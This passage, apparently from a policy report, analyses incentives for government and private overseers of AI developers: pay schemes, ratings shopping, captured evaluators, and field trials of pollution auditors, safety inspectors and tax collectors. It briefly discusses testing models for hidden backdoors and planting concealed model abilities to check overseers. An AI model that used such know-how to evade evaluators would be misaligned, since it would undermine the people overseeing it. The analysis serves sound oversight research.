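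This simplified version adds a chance of being overruled. An official can learn to test AI models for hidden backdoors at a personal cost of 6. Learning leads to better decisions, which are worth 2 to her this year. Next year, with more discretion, they are worth 10, but staying in government costs her 3 in lost pay. She has a 90 percent chance of keeping her job, and nobody who replaced her would have the skill. Learning is worth 2 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 8.3 to her, which is more than 6, so she learns.

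If her superiors sometimes overrule her and act as though she knew nothing, she loses the policy gains in those cases but still gives up the pay. Learning is worth 7.2 to her if the chance of being overruled is 10 percent, 6.1 if it is 20 percent, and 5.0 if it is 30 percent. Above about 21 percent, learning is no longer worthwhile, so she doesn't do it.

Better pay makes her more tolerant of being overruled. If staying costs her 1 instead of 3, she will learn as long as the chance of being overruled is below 37 percent. Job security matters too. At the original pay, even with no risk of being overruled, she won't learn if her chance of keeping the job is below 57 percent. An AI office funded one year at a time may have trouble offering that much security.

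The US government may have ignored its own testers when it blocked two Anthropic models. If it did this regularly, fewer officials would probably bother to master the tests.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the chance of being overruled is fixed. If superiors respond to evidence, an official who fears being overruled may do more research to persuade them. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson has studied how outside review changes the amount of research agencies do. Review can improve an agency's work, but reviewers see only part of it, so the agency may put too much effort into the visible part, such as a long report, and too little into, say, checking whether a test measured the right thing.

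AI skills are also easier to use in a job outside government than most officials' expertise. Gailmard and Patty accept that the outside labour market already rewards people for learning portable skills. Their argument still applies to skills that are useful only in government, such as knowing how to turn a test result into a legal order. For portable skills, the government's problem is keeping people who have other offers.

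### The pull of industry

In 2014 the economists Philip Bond and Vincent Glode modelled a labour market in which people of differing ability choose between banking and regulating banks. In their model, banks offer more to the most able workers, while regulation has other attractions, such as a sense of public service, so bankers are more skilled than regulators on average. When finance booms, banks draw away more of the best regulators, and misconduct rises.

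As a rough example, suppose workers' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Industry pays $3,000 a year for each point. The government pays everyone $150,000, and people value government work itself at another $60,000. Everyone below 70 joins the government and everyone above 70 joins industry. If a boom raises industry's rate to $4,000 a point, the cut-off falls to 52.5, and the average ability of government staff drops from 35 to about 26. To win back the people it lost, the government would have to raise its flat salary by $70,000 for everyone, including those who would have stayed anyway.

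One objection is that able people differ in how much pay they would give up to work in government, as the UK AI Security Institute's hires from leading developers show. In terms of the example, those people valued the work at far more than $60,000. It is hard to know how many more people would make the same choice, or how long those hired will stay.

The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials work harder. Suppose a thorough test has a 30 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, and an official will do the extra work only if she expects to gain more than 5. If finding a flaw adds 20 to her future earnings, her expected gain is 6, so she does the test. But if her most likely employer is the company whose flaw she would expose, and this reduces the 20 by more than 3.3, she is better off with a superficial test. Industry prospects therefore help most when many employers want skilled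 evaluators and no single developer dominates hiring.

In Leaver's model, the same wish to impress employers can also make a less able official avoid any decision that might reveal her limited ability. Leaver suggests appointing some older career civil servants, who have less to prove, and making more use of public audits that publicize good decisions as well as mistakes.

Pay and promotion rules can also help. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model how agencies can encourage committed staff to learn, seek promotion and stay, and find that the best policies are quite different depending on whether the private sector values what officials learn. An AI office probably needs both kinds of policy, because it employs both machine-learning engineers, whom any developer would hire, and specialists in government procedure. Statistical studies of real careers can test some of these predictions.

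### What each model predicts

The table extends each model to spending on evaluation, which most of them don't cover directly.

| Model | Too little evaluation | About enough | Too much evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of exposure (Leaver) | Firms expose only tough mistakes, and officials doubt their own ability | Outsiders learn the truth after every decision, or officials care little about reputation | Critics expose only generous mistakes |
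| Complaints (Prendergast) | Applicants complain about refusals, and managers rarely check approvals | Managers check enough approvals, or victims complain too | Managers allow extra delay so that officials dare to refuse |
| Earlier mistakes (Boot and Thakor) | A new finding would reveal a past error that might otherwise stay hidden | Hiding a problem costs the regulator more than admitting it | No clear case |
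| Waiting and learning (Carpenter) | The regulator feels the cost of delay but little of the harm | It feels both in proportion to the public's losses | It feels the harm but little of the cost of delay |
| Expertise (Gailmard and Patty; Stephenson) | Superiors often overrule experts, or jobs are insecure | Experts can use what they learn, and the public values it as much as they do | Experts value the results more than the public does, or do visible research to satisfy reviewers |
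| Careers (Bond and Glode) | Industry outbids the government, or punishes officials who embarrass it | Pay or commitment keeps able staff, and many employers reward careful work | Officials run showy tests to impress employers |

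## Models of private overseers paid to find unsafe practice

A government that can't recruit or keep enough skilled testers could license private companies to do the testing and make AI developers pay for it. Whether private overseers would catch more unsafe practice depends on what they are paid for, and some payment schemes that look sensible give them no reason to test well.

### Regulatory markets

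*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments create an industry of licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the firms these regulators would oversee. They first circulated the idea in 2019.

In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and audits them afterwards. Every firm in the industry must hire a private regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulator may impose requirements on the firm and collect fines. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might demand the vehicles' data and use machine learning to spot driving that is likely to cause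 accidents.

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more skill, but they don't answer to voters, and their standards can be vague. Under one international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives for matters like fairness and works out the technical detail itself. A regulatory market would let the government keep choosing the goals while drawing private money into better testing technology, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector will build.

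Competition would improve the tests only indirectly. Hadfield and Clark want overseers to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they achieve public goals, because every licensed overseer should already be meeting the government's targets. If the government enforces those targets, an overseer can win customers only by finding a cheaper way to meet them. But the easiest way for an overseer to cut prices is to test less if the government can't tell when it falls short.

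Some targets are easy to enforce. A Chinese technical standard requires generative AI services to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions they should refuse, and at most 5 percent of the test questions they should answer. An official can check this by asking the questions. It is far harder to check whether an overseer was right that a model can't help build a biological weapon.

### How client choice inflates ratings

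Credit rating agencies are a well-studied example of overseers paid by the firms they judge. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists tried to explain why agencies had given high ratings to so many bad investments.

In 2009 Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their model, agencies make unbiased but noisy estimates, and the seller gets several and publishes the most favourable. Investors don't account for the ratings the seller leaves unpublished.

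Suppose an AI model needs a safety score of 75 to pass, and its true score is 70. Each overseer's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, so a single overseer would fail the model 84 percent of the time. If the developer can hire three overseers and show the government only the best result, the model fails only when all three overseers fail it. If their errors are independent, this happens 60 percent of the time, even though no overseer cheats.

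The damage from shopping around depends on how noisy the tests are. With a standard deviation of 2, the detection rate is 99 percent with one overseer and 98 percent when the developer picks the most favorable of three, so shopping around hardly helps the developer. With a standard deviation of 10, the rate drops from 69 percent with one overseer to 33 percent with the most favorable of three. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping inflates ratings more when financial products are complex, because rating agencies then disagree more. Frontier AI models are also hard to evaluate, so overseers may well disagree about them.

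An investor who knew about ratings shopping could give the published rating less weight. A regulator can't do the same under a law that accepts a pass from any licensed overseer, unless the law also requires developers to report every test they commissioned.

In 2012, Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published a model in which rating agencies can be dishonest. An agency privately learns how good a product is and offers the seller a rating. The seller pays only if it accepts the rating, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency inflates the rating and the product later fails, its reputation suffers and it loses future business.

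For example, suppose an overseer earns 10 for passing a model and would lose 50 in future business if exposed for passing an unsafe one. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent, cheating loses it 15 on average, so it stays honest. If the chance is 10 percent, the average loss is 5, so it passes the unsafe model. An overseer with many competitors may have less future business to lose. If exposure would lose it 25, it cheats even when the chance of exposure is 30 percent, because the average loss is 7.5.

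Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that competition can make ratings less useful because sellers can shop for the most generous agency. They also found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings during booms and when many investors trust ratings without question. They suggested making sellers pay before they learn the rating and publishing every rating. This removes the agency's reward for giving a good rating and the seller's option of hiding a bad one, although a seller could still avoid an agency with a reputation for strictness.

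Competition therefore works as Hadfield and Clark hope only if something punishes lenient overseers. The punishment could come from the government.

### A model of overseers and racing firms

Before devising the curve of detection rates for AI tests, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how a government should pay private overseers. *Both Eyes Open* compares bounty incentives, which pay an overseer only when it catches unsafe practice, with vigilant incentives, which pay it by default and withdraw the money if it missed something. The published version (Bova 2024) calls bounties "Adversarial Incentives" but reaches the same main results.

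The model has 50 overseers, 50 AI firms and a government that sets the overseers' pay. Each overseer first decides whether to invest in good tests. Investing lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it a detection rate of 60 percent in the main example. An overseer that doesn't invest breaks even and detects nothing.

Firms see whether their overseer has invested before they decide how to behave. They can always develop AI safely, always develop it unsafely, or develop it safely only if their overseer has invested. Pairs of firms then race to bring a new AI capability to market.

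### When firms race too fast

The winner of a safe race earns 100 per unit of time. Safety measures cost each safe firm 1. An unsafe firm works s times as fast, so it beats a safe rival and collects the prize sooner, which makes the prize worth 100 × s per unit of time. But with probability R, its AI causes a disaster and the firm gets nothing.

Without detection, two safe firms each have an even chance of winning, so each earns 50 − 1 = 49 on average. Two unsafe firms each earn 50s(1 − R). If a safe firm races an unsafe one, the unsafe firm earns 100s(1 − R) and the safe firm loses 1.

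Bova and colleagues measure society's interest by the firms' total earnings. If we ignore the small cost of safety, two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones when 50 > 50s(1 − R), or R > 1 − 1/s. When unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), safety is in society's interest if the risk of disaster, R, is above 1/3.

The firms choose safety only at a higher risk. In this model, firms that copy each other's successes usually end up with whichever behaviour earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe firm averages half of 50, or 25. An unsafe firm averages 75s(1 − R), the midpoint of 100s(1 − R) and 50s(1 − R). Safety earns more if 25 > 75s(1 − R), so R must be above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed advantage of 1.5, this threshold is 7/9.

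So when the risk of disaster is between about 1/3 and 7/9, society wants safety but firms don't choose it. Bova and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. The preprint and Bova's published version both reverse the two inequalities, which would mean that society wants safety only when disaster is unlikely and that no dilemma zone exists. Their payoff tables also leave s out of the earnings of an unsafe firm that beats a safe one. Without s, the zone would end at 5/7.

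The next table shows average earnings, with the missing s restored, when the risk is 60 percent and the speed advantage is 1.5. An overseer that catches an unsafe firm slows it to half the speed of a safe firm, so the unsafe firm has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

| Firm | Rival | Earnings if the overseer hasn't invested | Earnings if the overseer has invested |
|---|---|---|---|
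| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25 |

If the overseer hasn't invested, a firm earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both firms earn 30 when they could have earned 49. Once the overseer has invested, a firm earns more by being safe, again whatever its rival does, so an overseer that would miss 40 percent of unsafe firms can still deter every firm from being unsafe.

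### Bounties and vigilant pay

Suppose the government offers overseers a payment of 1.2, slightly more than the cost of investing. The table shows what an overseer earns after that cost.

| Firms' behaviour | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant pay, invests | Vigilant pay, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
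| Safe only when watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because the firms' best response in the example is to be safe only when watched. Under a bounty, an overseer that invests therefore has no unsafe firms to catch and loses 1, so it is better off not investing. Raising the bounty to 100 wouldn't change this, and could make things worse, because only overseers that haven't invested face unsafe firms. If such an overseer catches 20 percent of them, it earns 20 from a bounty of 100 without having invested.

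Under vigilant pay, an overseer that invests keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a net profit of 0.2. One that doesn't invest fails to detect its unsafe firms, so it loses the payment and earns nothing. The overseer therefore invests, and the firms behave safely.

The payment has to be larger if overseers with poor tests sometimes get lucky. Let g be the payment and p the detection rate of an overseer that hasn't invested. This overseer keeps its payment only if it catches both of the racing firms, which has probability p². It expects to earn gp², while an overseer that invests earns g − 1. Investing is better if g − 1 > gp², which rearranges to

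g > 1/(1 − p²).

When p is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. The minimum rises to 1.33 when p is 0.5 and 2.78 when p is 0.8. A payment of 1.2 is enough only when p is below about 0.41. This limit is useful because the government gains less by paying for expensive tests when the cheap ones are better.

Bova's published version also tests a mix of the two schemes. Turning 20 percent of the payment into a bounty is enough to ruin the market, while turning 10 percent into one does little harm. The payoffs suggest that the harm comes from cutting the vigilant payment rather than from the bounty itself. Taking 20 percent out of 1.2 leaves vigilant pay of 0.96, which is less than the cost of investing, while taking out 10 percent leaves 1.08. A small bounty on top of the full vigilant payment should do no harm if overseers with poor tests catch nothing.

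### Learning by copying

The argument so far assumes that overseers and firms reason perfectly about each other. Bova and colleagues also use evolutionary game theory, in which overseers and firms try strategies and copy whoever seems to be doing well. From time to time, a firm compares itself with another firm chosen at random. If the other earns D more, the first copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)). If β is 0.02, a firm copies a rival that earns 30 more about 65 percent of the time. Overseers copy each other in the same way.

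Very rarely, somebody tries a new strategy, which either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next experiment. If there are N firms, the probability that it spreads to all of them is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β[D(1) + … + D(j)])), summed over j from 1 to N − 1,

where D(k) is how much more the new strategy earns than the old one when k firms use it.

With the payoffs above, if the overseers haven't invested, a single unsafe firm among 49 safe ones has about a 23 percent chance of converting all the others, while a single safe firm among 49 unsafe ones has less than a one-in-a-billion chance. If the overseers have invested, the single safe firm's chance rises to about 22 percent.

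The market spends nearly all its time in six states where all overseers act alike and all firms act alike. How often it moves between them determines the share of time it spends in each. With bounties, overseers in the dilemma zone end up not investing and firms stay unsafe. With vigilant pay, overseers often invest.

They sometimes stop because, as long as overseers invest, firms that are always safe earn the same as firms that are safe only when watched, so firms can drift from one strategy to the other by chance. Once firms are always safe, an overseer can earn 1.2 instead of 0.2 by giving up its tests. When enough overseers have done so, some firms start to take risks again.

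Cutting the number of overseers from 50 to about 10 makes no difference, but cutting the number of AI firms to about 10 weakens the effect of vigilant pay, because luck plays a bigger part in what a small group learns. Bova accepts that auditing may be inadequate with so few firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading firms, and they probably plan ahead more than they copy.

### The best detection rate and the cost of caution

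In this model, overseers can be too good at detecting unsafe practice. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60 percent brings firms' behaviour closest to society's interest. At that rate, with a speed advantage of 1.5, firms choose safety once the risk of disaster exceeds about 43 percent, fairly close to the threshold of about one third above which safety is in society's interest.

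At a detection rate of 90 percent, firms would choose safety even if disaster were impossible, because a firm racing a safe rival would earn 49 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe. Both firms would then earn 49, but without the overseer they could have worked faster and earned 75 each. Bova and colleagues call this loss overregulation.

Paying overseers too much has a similar effect. Welfare jumps once the payment passes 1 but falls if the payment gets too large, because overseers then invest even where they can't deter firms and society would accept the risk. According to the payoff table, a payment of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, is the point at which overseers start investing against firms that are always unsafe, although Bova's published version reports the change at 2.

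These warnings about overregulation depend on a strange assumption in the basic model, that in a disaster the firm loses its prize and nobody else is hurt. Under that assumption, if unsafe firms are four times as fast, society would accept any risk of disaster below 75 percent. Bova uses large language models as an illustration, with a speed advantage of about 4 and a risk of about 50 percent, and concludes that auditing them would mainly lead to overregulation. Few people would accept a 50 percent chance of a disaster that affected them. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing looks much better, and if the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern.

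### If firms can't see the overseer's effort

The case against bounties assumes that firms know how good their overseer's tests are before they decide how to behave. Suppose they don't, and an overseer checks one firm that is unsafe with probability x. Under a bounty of g, the overseer expects to earn nothing if it doesn't invest and 0.6gx if it does. Under vigilant pay, an overseer that doesn't invest keeps its payment only if the firm is safe, so it expects g(1 − x). One that invests loses the payment only if the firm is unsafe and it misses this, so it expects g(1 − 0.4x). Investing therefore raises the overseer's expected pay by 0.6gx under both schemes.

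Both schemes now give overseers the same incentive to invest, but vigilant pay costs the government more. Overseers and firms settle where 0.6gx equals 1, the cost of investing, with g the bounty and x the share of firms that are unsafe. A bounty of 10 would therefore leave about 17 percent of firms unsafe. The model has the same structure as the inspection game, with the bounty replacing the regulator's own loss from a missed violation.

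AI developers probably see much of their overseers' effort. They know who works for the overseer and what it has found before, and if they run the AI model on their own computers, they can record every question the overseer asks it. In a client-pays market, they also choose the overseer. But a developer makes many decisions about safety, such as what data to train on, before an overseer starts work on the AI model. The case for vigilant pay is therefore weaker in practice than in the theoretical model, though some case for it remains.

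### If the government can't find what overseers missed

Vigilant pay also requires the government to find out what overseers missed. The payoff table assumes it always does. If it finds only a share m of the misses, an overseer that never invests keeps its payment the rest of the time, so its expected payment is g(1 − m). Investing is better only if g > 1/m. A payment of 1.2 works if the government finds more than 83 percent of the misses. If it finds 10 percent, the payment has to be over 10.

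The government could instead fine overseers for misses. If it finds 10 percent of the misses, a fine of about 9 on top of losing the 1.2 would be enough. Bova finds that large penalties can drive out overseers with poor tests at all but the lowest levels of risk. But good overseers also miss things, and they may leave the market if they can't avoid the fines.

Waiting for accidents is a poor way to find what overseers miss, because many misses never cause a visible accident and the worst could cause a catastrophe. The government could instead retest a random sample of models, as was done with factories in a field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat. But it would need its own skilled staff to do this, and the difficulty of hiring them is a large part of the case for private overseers.

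Bova's published version makes the same point and describes private auditing as a complement to government regulation. It still compares the two, and favours private overseers when the risk is uncertain. Unlike private overseers, a government regulator with the same 60 percent detection rate deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. But it also keeps testing and slowing firms when society would prefer that they took the risk, whereas private overseers stop because they earn nothing.

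Bova's comparison assumes that the government regulator always invests in good tests, while private overseers respond to incentives. Real agencies may not always invest, for the reasons given in the inspection game and the models of blame and careers. An agency that underinvests would also leave firms in the dilemma zone unsafe, and one that could choose when to test might avoid some of the overregulation. A government unwilling to pay for its own evaluations may also be unwilling to pay for the checks that keep private overseers honest.

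### Testing the overseer with planted violations

In 2012 the economist David Rahman offered a partial answer to the question of who monitors the monitor. In his model, a manager occasionally tells a worker secretly to slack off, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell which cases are planted, so it has a reason to keep looking even when the worker would otherwise never slack off.

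Planting violations fixes the main weakness of bounties by ensuring that there is always something to catch. Suppose the government plants a violation in 10 percent of the cases an overseer checks and pays 20 for each one found. An overseer that has invested finds 60 percent of them and earns an average of 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2 per case, or 0.2 after the cost of investing. An overseer that detects nothing earns nothing. The government spends as much as it would on vigilant pay, but it doesn't need to discover any real misses because it already knows where it planted the violations. It also learns the overseer's detection rate, at least for the kinds of violation it plants.

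To test an overseer of AI developers, the government could give it a model with a hidden backdoor, or ask a developer to conceal one of its model's abilities. The planted flaws would have to look like real ones, or overseers would learn to find only the planted ones. Making convincing flaws takes technical skill, and the developer would have to keep them secret from an overseer it may be paying. These tests can only cover dangers that someone has already thought of, so an overseer could do well on them and still miss a new kind of hazard.

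### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Developers can also shop for good results by taking the same test many times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before it released Llama 4. The same research estimated that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points. This is the same selection effect that Skreta and Veldkamp described, but with a single rater.

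Dave and colleagues simulate a market in which the evaluator sells this kind of access. Six AI developers divide their money among research, safety and products over 40 monthly rounds, while customers, investors and a regulator respond to published scores and accidents. In one version, the evaluator is a company that depends on developers for income. Developers can pay for up to ten attempts per round and keep the best score, and those that pay learn in advance roughly what new tests will reward.

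In 30 pairs of simulation runs, the developers, investors and regulator followed fixed rules, while in two other pairs large language models made their decisions. Market concentration, measured on a scale where 1 means a single developer has all the customers, rose by 0.041 on average with fixed rules and fell by 0.029 with language models.

Dave and colleagues say neither effect is established. With fixed rules, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five. The language model result comes from two pairs of runs. In ordinary runs with one of the language models, concentration ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 depending on the random starting conditions. The opposite signs may mean that the effect of a captured evaluator depends on how developers reason, or they may be noise.

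In both pairs of language model runs, scores exaggerated models' service to customers slightly more when the evaluator sold access, and average spending on safety fell slightly. This is the direction the rating models predict, but two pairs of runs are very weak evidence. The simulation has only one evaluator, so it can't show whether competition between overseers would have made the scores more or less accurate.

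## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and public pay

A model can show why an overseer might write a false report to please a client, but not how often this happens. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how often it happened among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They also tested whether hiring and paying the auditors differently would make them more honest.

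### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and plants had to change auditor after three years, but nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

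The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Nothing changed for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

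Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the auditors' readings checked at plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

| System | Readings over the limit, from back-checks | Readings over the limit, from auditors | Share of violations reported, at most |
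|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 44% | 16% | 35% |
| Reformed | 39% | 33% | 86% |

The last column is a rough detection rate, the auditors' figure divided by the back-checkers'. The true rates could be lower, because some readings that auditors reported as violations may have been legal when the back-checkers came. An auditor that measures a violation and hides it lowers this rate as much as one that never takes the measurement.

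The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in smoke, 73 percent of auditors' readings under the usual system fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of back-checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. The reform reduced the share of auditors' readings in that range to 39 percent, still well above the 14 percent for back-checks at the same plants, so some false reporting continued.

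Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings within the legal limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The same firms were therefore more honest under the reformed incentives, which is hard to explain by the reform attracting better auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

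Pollution fell without much of a rise in compliance because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest fifth of plants, which risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off its power in under 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. In terms of the inspection game, the reform raised the detection rate everywhere, but the fine was large enough to matter only for the worst polluters.

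The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were dirty too. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

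### Which parts of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks all started together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Each probably depends on the others. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. If pay rose without back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. The trial didn't test these theoretical arguments.

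Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the reform, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the new pay began. The researchers didn't randomize the timing, so something else that changed that season may explain the jump. Back-checks may also improve accuracy by themselves, because audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the usual system then reported more accurately at such plants.

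Auditors earned the same accuracy payment whether they correctly reported a clean plant or a dirty one. Unlike a bounty, the payment therefore kept rewarding careful work when plants obeyed the rules, as vigilant incentives do.

The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. Each year, around 30 percent of plants submitted no audit despite the risk of closure, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit one. The regulator was also unusually cooperative. It approved the reforms being studied and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the trial's funders. A regulator that preferred not to know about pollution might have made less use of honest reports.

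### More inspections by the same regulator

In a second trial, which concerned government inspectors rather than private auditors, the researchers paid for more inspections. The sample was 960 plants in three districts of Gujarat, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. The regulator inspected 479 of them as usual. The other 481 were guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had about a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter, or roughly three visits a year. Officials couldn't choose which plants got the extra visits.

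In a 2014 working paper on the trial, the researchers reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those at five times the limit or more, or to impose costly penalties. A few more plants complied, but average emissions didn't fall significantly, so an agency that judged itself by inspections and citations would have mistaken the programme for a success.

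Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, explain the weak result by where the extra visits went. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can visit 20 of them. On average, it would reach 2 of the 10 by choosing at random, and 6 if its officials' suspicions were three times as good as chance. The regulator rarely imposes severe penalties on other plants, so most visits to them end in a letter.

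The researchers fitted a model of the regulator to the trial's results and used it to simulate different ways of assigning inspections. Inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. Governments often restrict inspectors' discretion because they worry about favouritism or bribes. The trial can't rule out that some inspectors in Gujarat abused their discretion, but on average it did more good than harm.

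The regulator's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An agency with a small budget may therefore gain more from learning where to inspect than from inspecting more often. Tougher penalties for moderate polluters might also have made the random visits more useful, but the trial didn't vary penalties, so we don't know by how much.

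### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' own logs. An inspection can make an employer keep better logs and so appear to have more accidents.

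They found no harm to jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival. The study covered about 800 workplaces, so it could have missed a small loss of jobs. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports their estimate that random inspections across the United States would save about $6 billion. That estimate assumes other workplaces would respond as these did.

One reason random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat may be that employers gain from preventing injuries, through lower insurance costs and fewer lost working days, while textile plants gain little from cleaner waste water. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine may therefore be telling the employer something useful. The comparisons also differ, since the Californian study compared inspected workplaces with ones not chosen for inspection, while many plants in Gujarat were already getting visits.

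In 2023 the same researchers published a study of how to target inspections better. They studied a programme in which the federal safety agency, OSHA, listed dangerous workplaces and inspected a random selection of them. The programme concentrated on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a funder's summary of the research. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9 percent. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead.

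Part of the difference comes from confusing a high injury rate with a large number of injuries. Suppose one workplace has 50 workers and 5 injuries a year, while another has 500 workers and 30 injuries. The first has the higher rate, at 10 injuries per 100 workers compared with 6, but an inspection that prevents 9 percent of injuries would prevent only 0.45 a year there and 2.7 at the second. A single year's injury rate is also unreliable at a small workplace, where one bad week can double it. The researchers found that OSHA could have achieved much of the improvement without machine learning, by targeting workplaces that had averaged the most injuries over several years.

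These gains are estimates of what would have happened under rules that OSHA didn't use. Employers might also report fewer injuries if they knew that the numbers determined who got inspected.

### Performance pay for tax collectors in Punjab

The Gujarat reform paid auditors for accuracy. In Pakistan's Punjab province, the economists Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken tested something closer to a bounty, paying property tax collectors according to how much they collected. They randomly assigned 482 tax units to ordinary pay or one of three bonus schemes, and published the results in 2016. In the simplest scheme, a unit's staff shared an average of about 30 percent of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on past years. The other two schemes adjusted the bonus for factors such as the accuracy of assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction.

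After two years, revenue was about 10 percent higher in the units with bonuses than in those without. The simplest scheme raised revenue the most, by about 14 percent, and its taxpayers were almost as satisfied as those under the more elaborate schemes.

The extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes.

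A bonus for tax collectors can raise both tax revenue and bribes. Suppose an owner owes 100 in tax, but the collector records a lower value for the property, so the owner pays 40 in tax and a bribe of 20, saving 40 overall. With a 30 percent bonus, an honest assessment would bring in 60 more in tax and earn the collector 18. The minimum bribe the collector would accept to record the lower value therefore rises by 18. If the bribe rises to 38, the owner still saves 22, and the government gets nothing extra. Tax revenue rises only where the owner and collector can't agree on a new bribe.

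For overseers of AI, the equivalent of a bribe might be a lucrative contract or the promise of a job. If overseers earn a bounty for reporting problems, a developer has to offer them more to stay silent, but a developer with a valuable model to release may be able to afford that. Back-checks make silence riskier because someone else may find what the overseer left out.

The evidence on bribes comes from surveys of taxpayers, some of whom may have lied. Tax revenue is also unusually easy to count. A bonus based on the number of dangers found in AI models could reward an overseer for reporting trivial ones, because there is no equivalent of a tax payment to confirm that a danger was real.

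### Higher salaries for public jobs in Mexico

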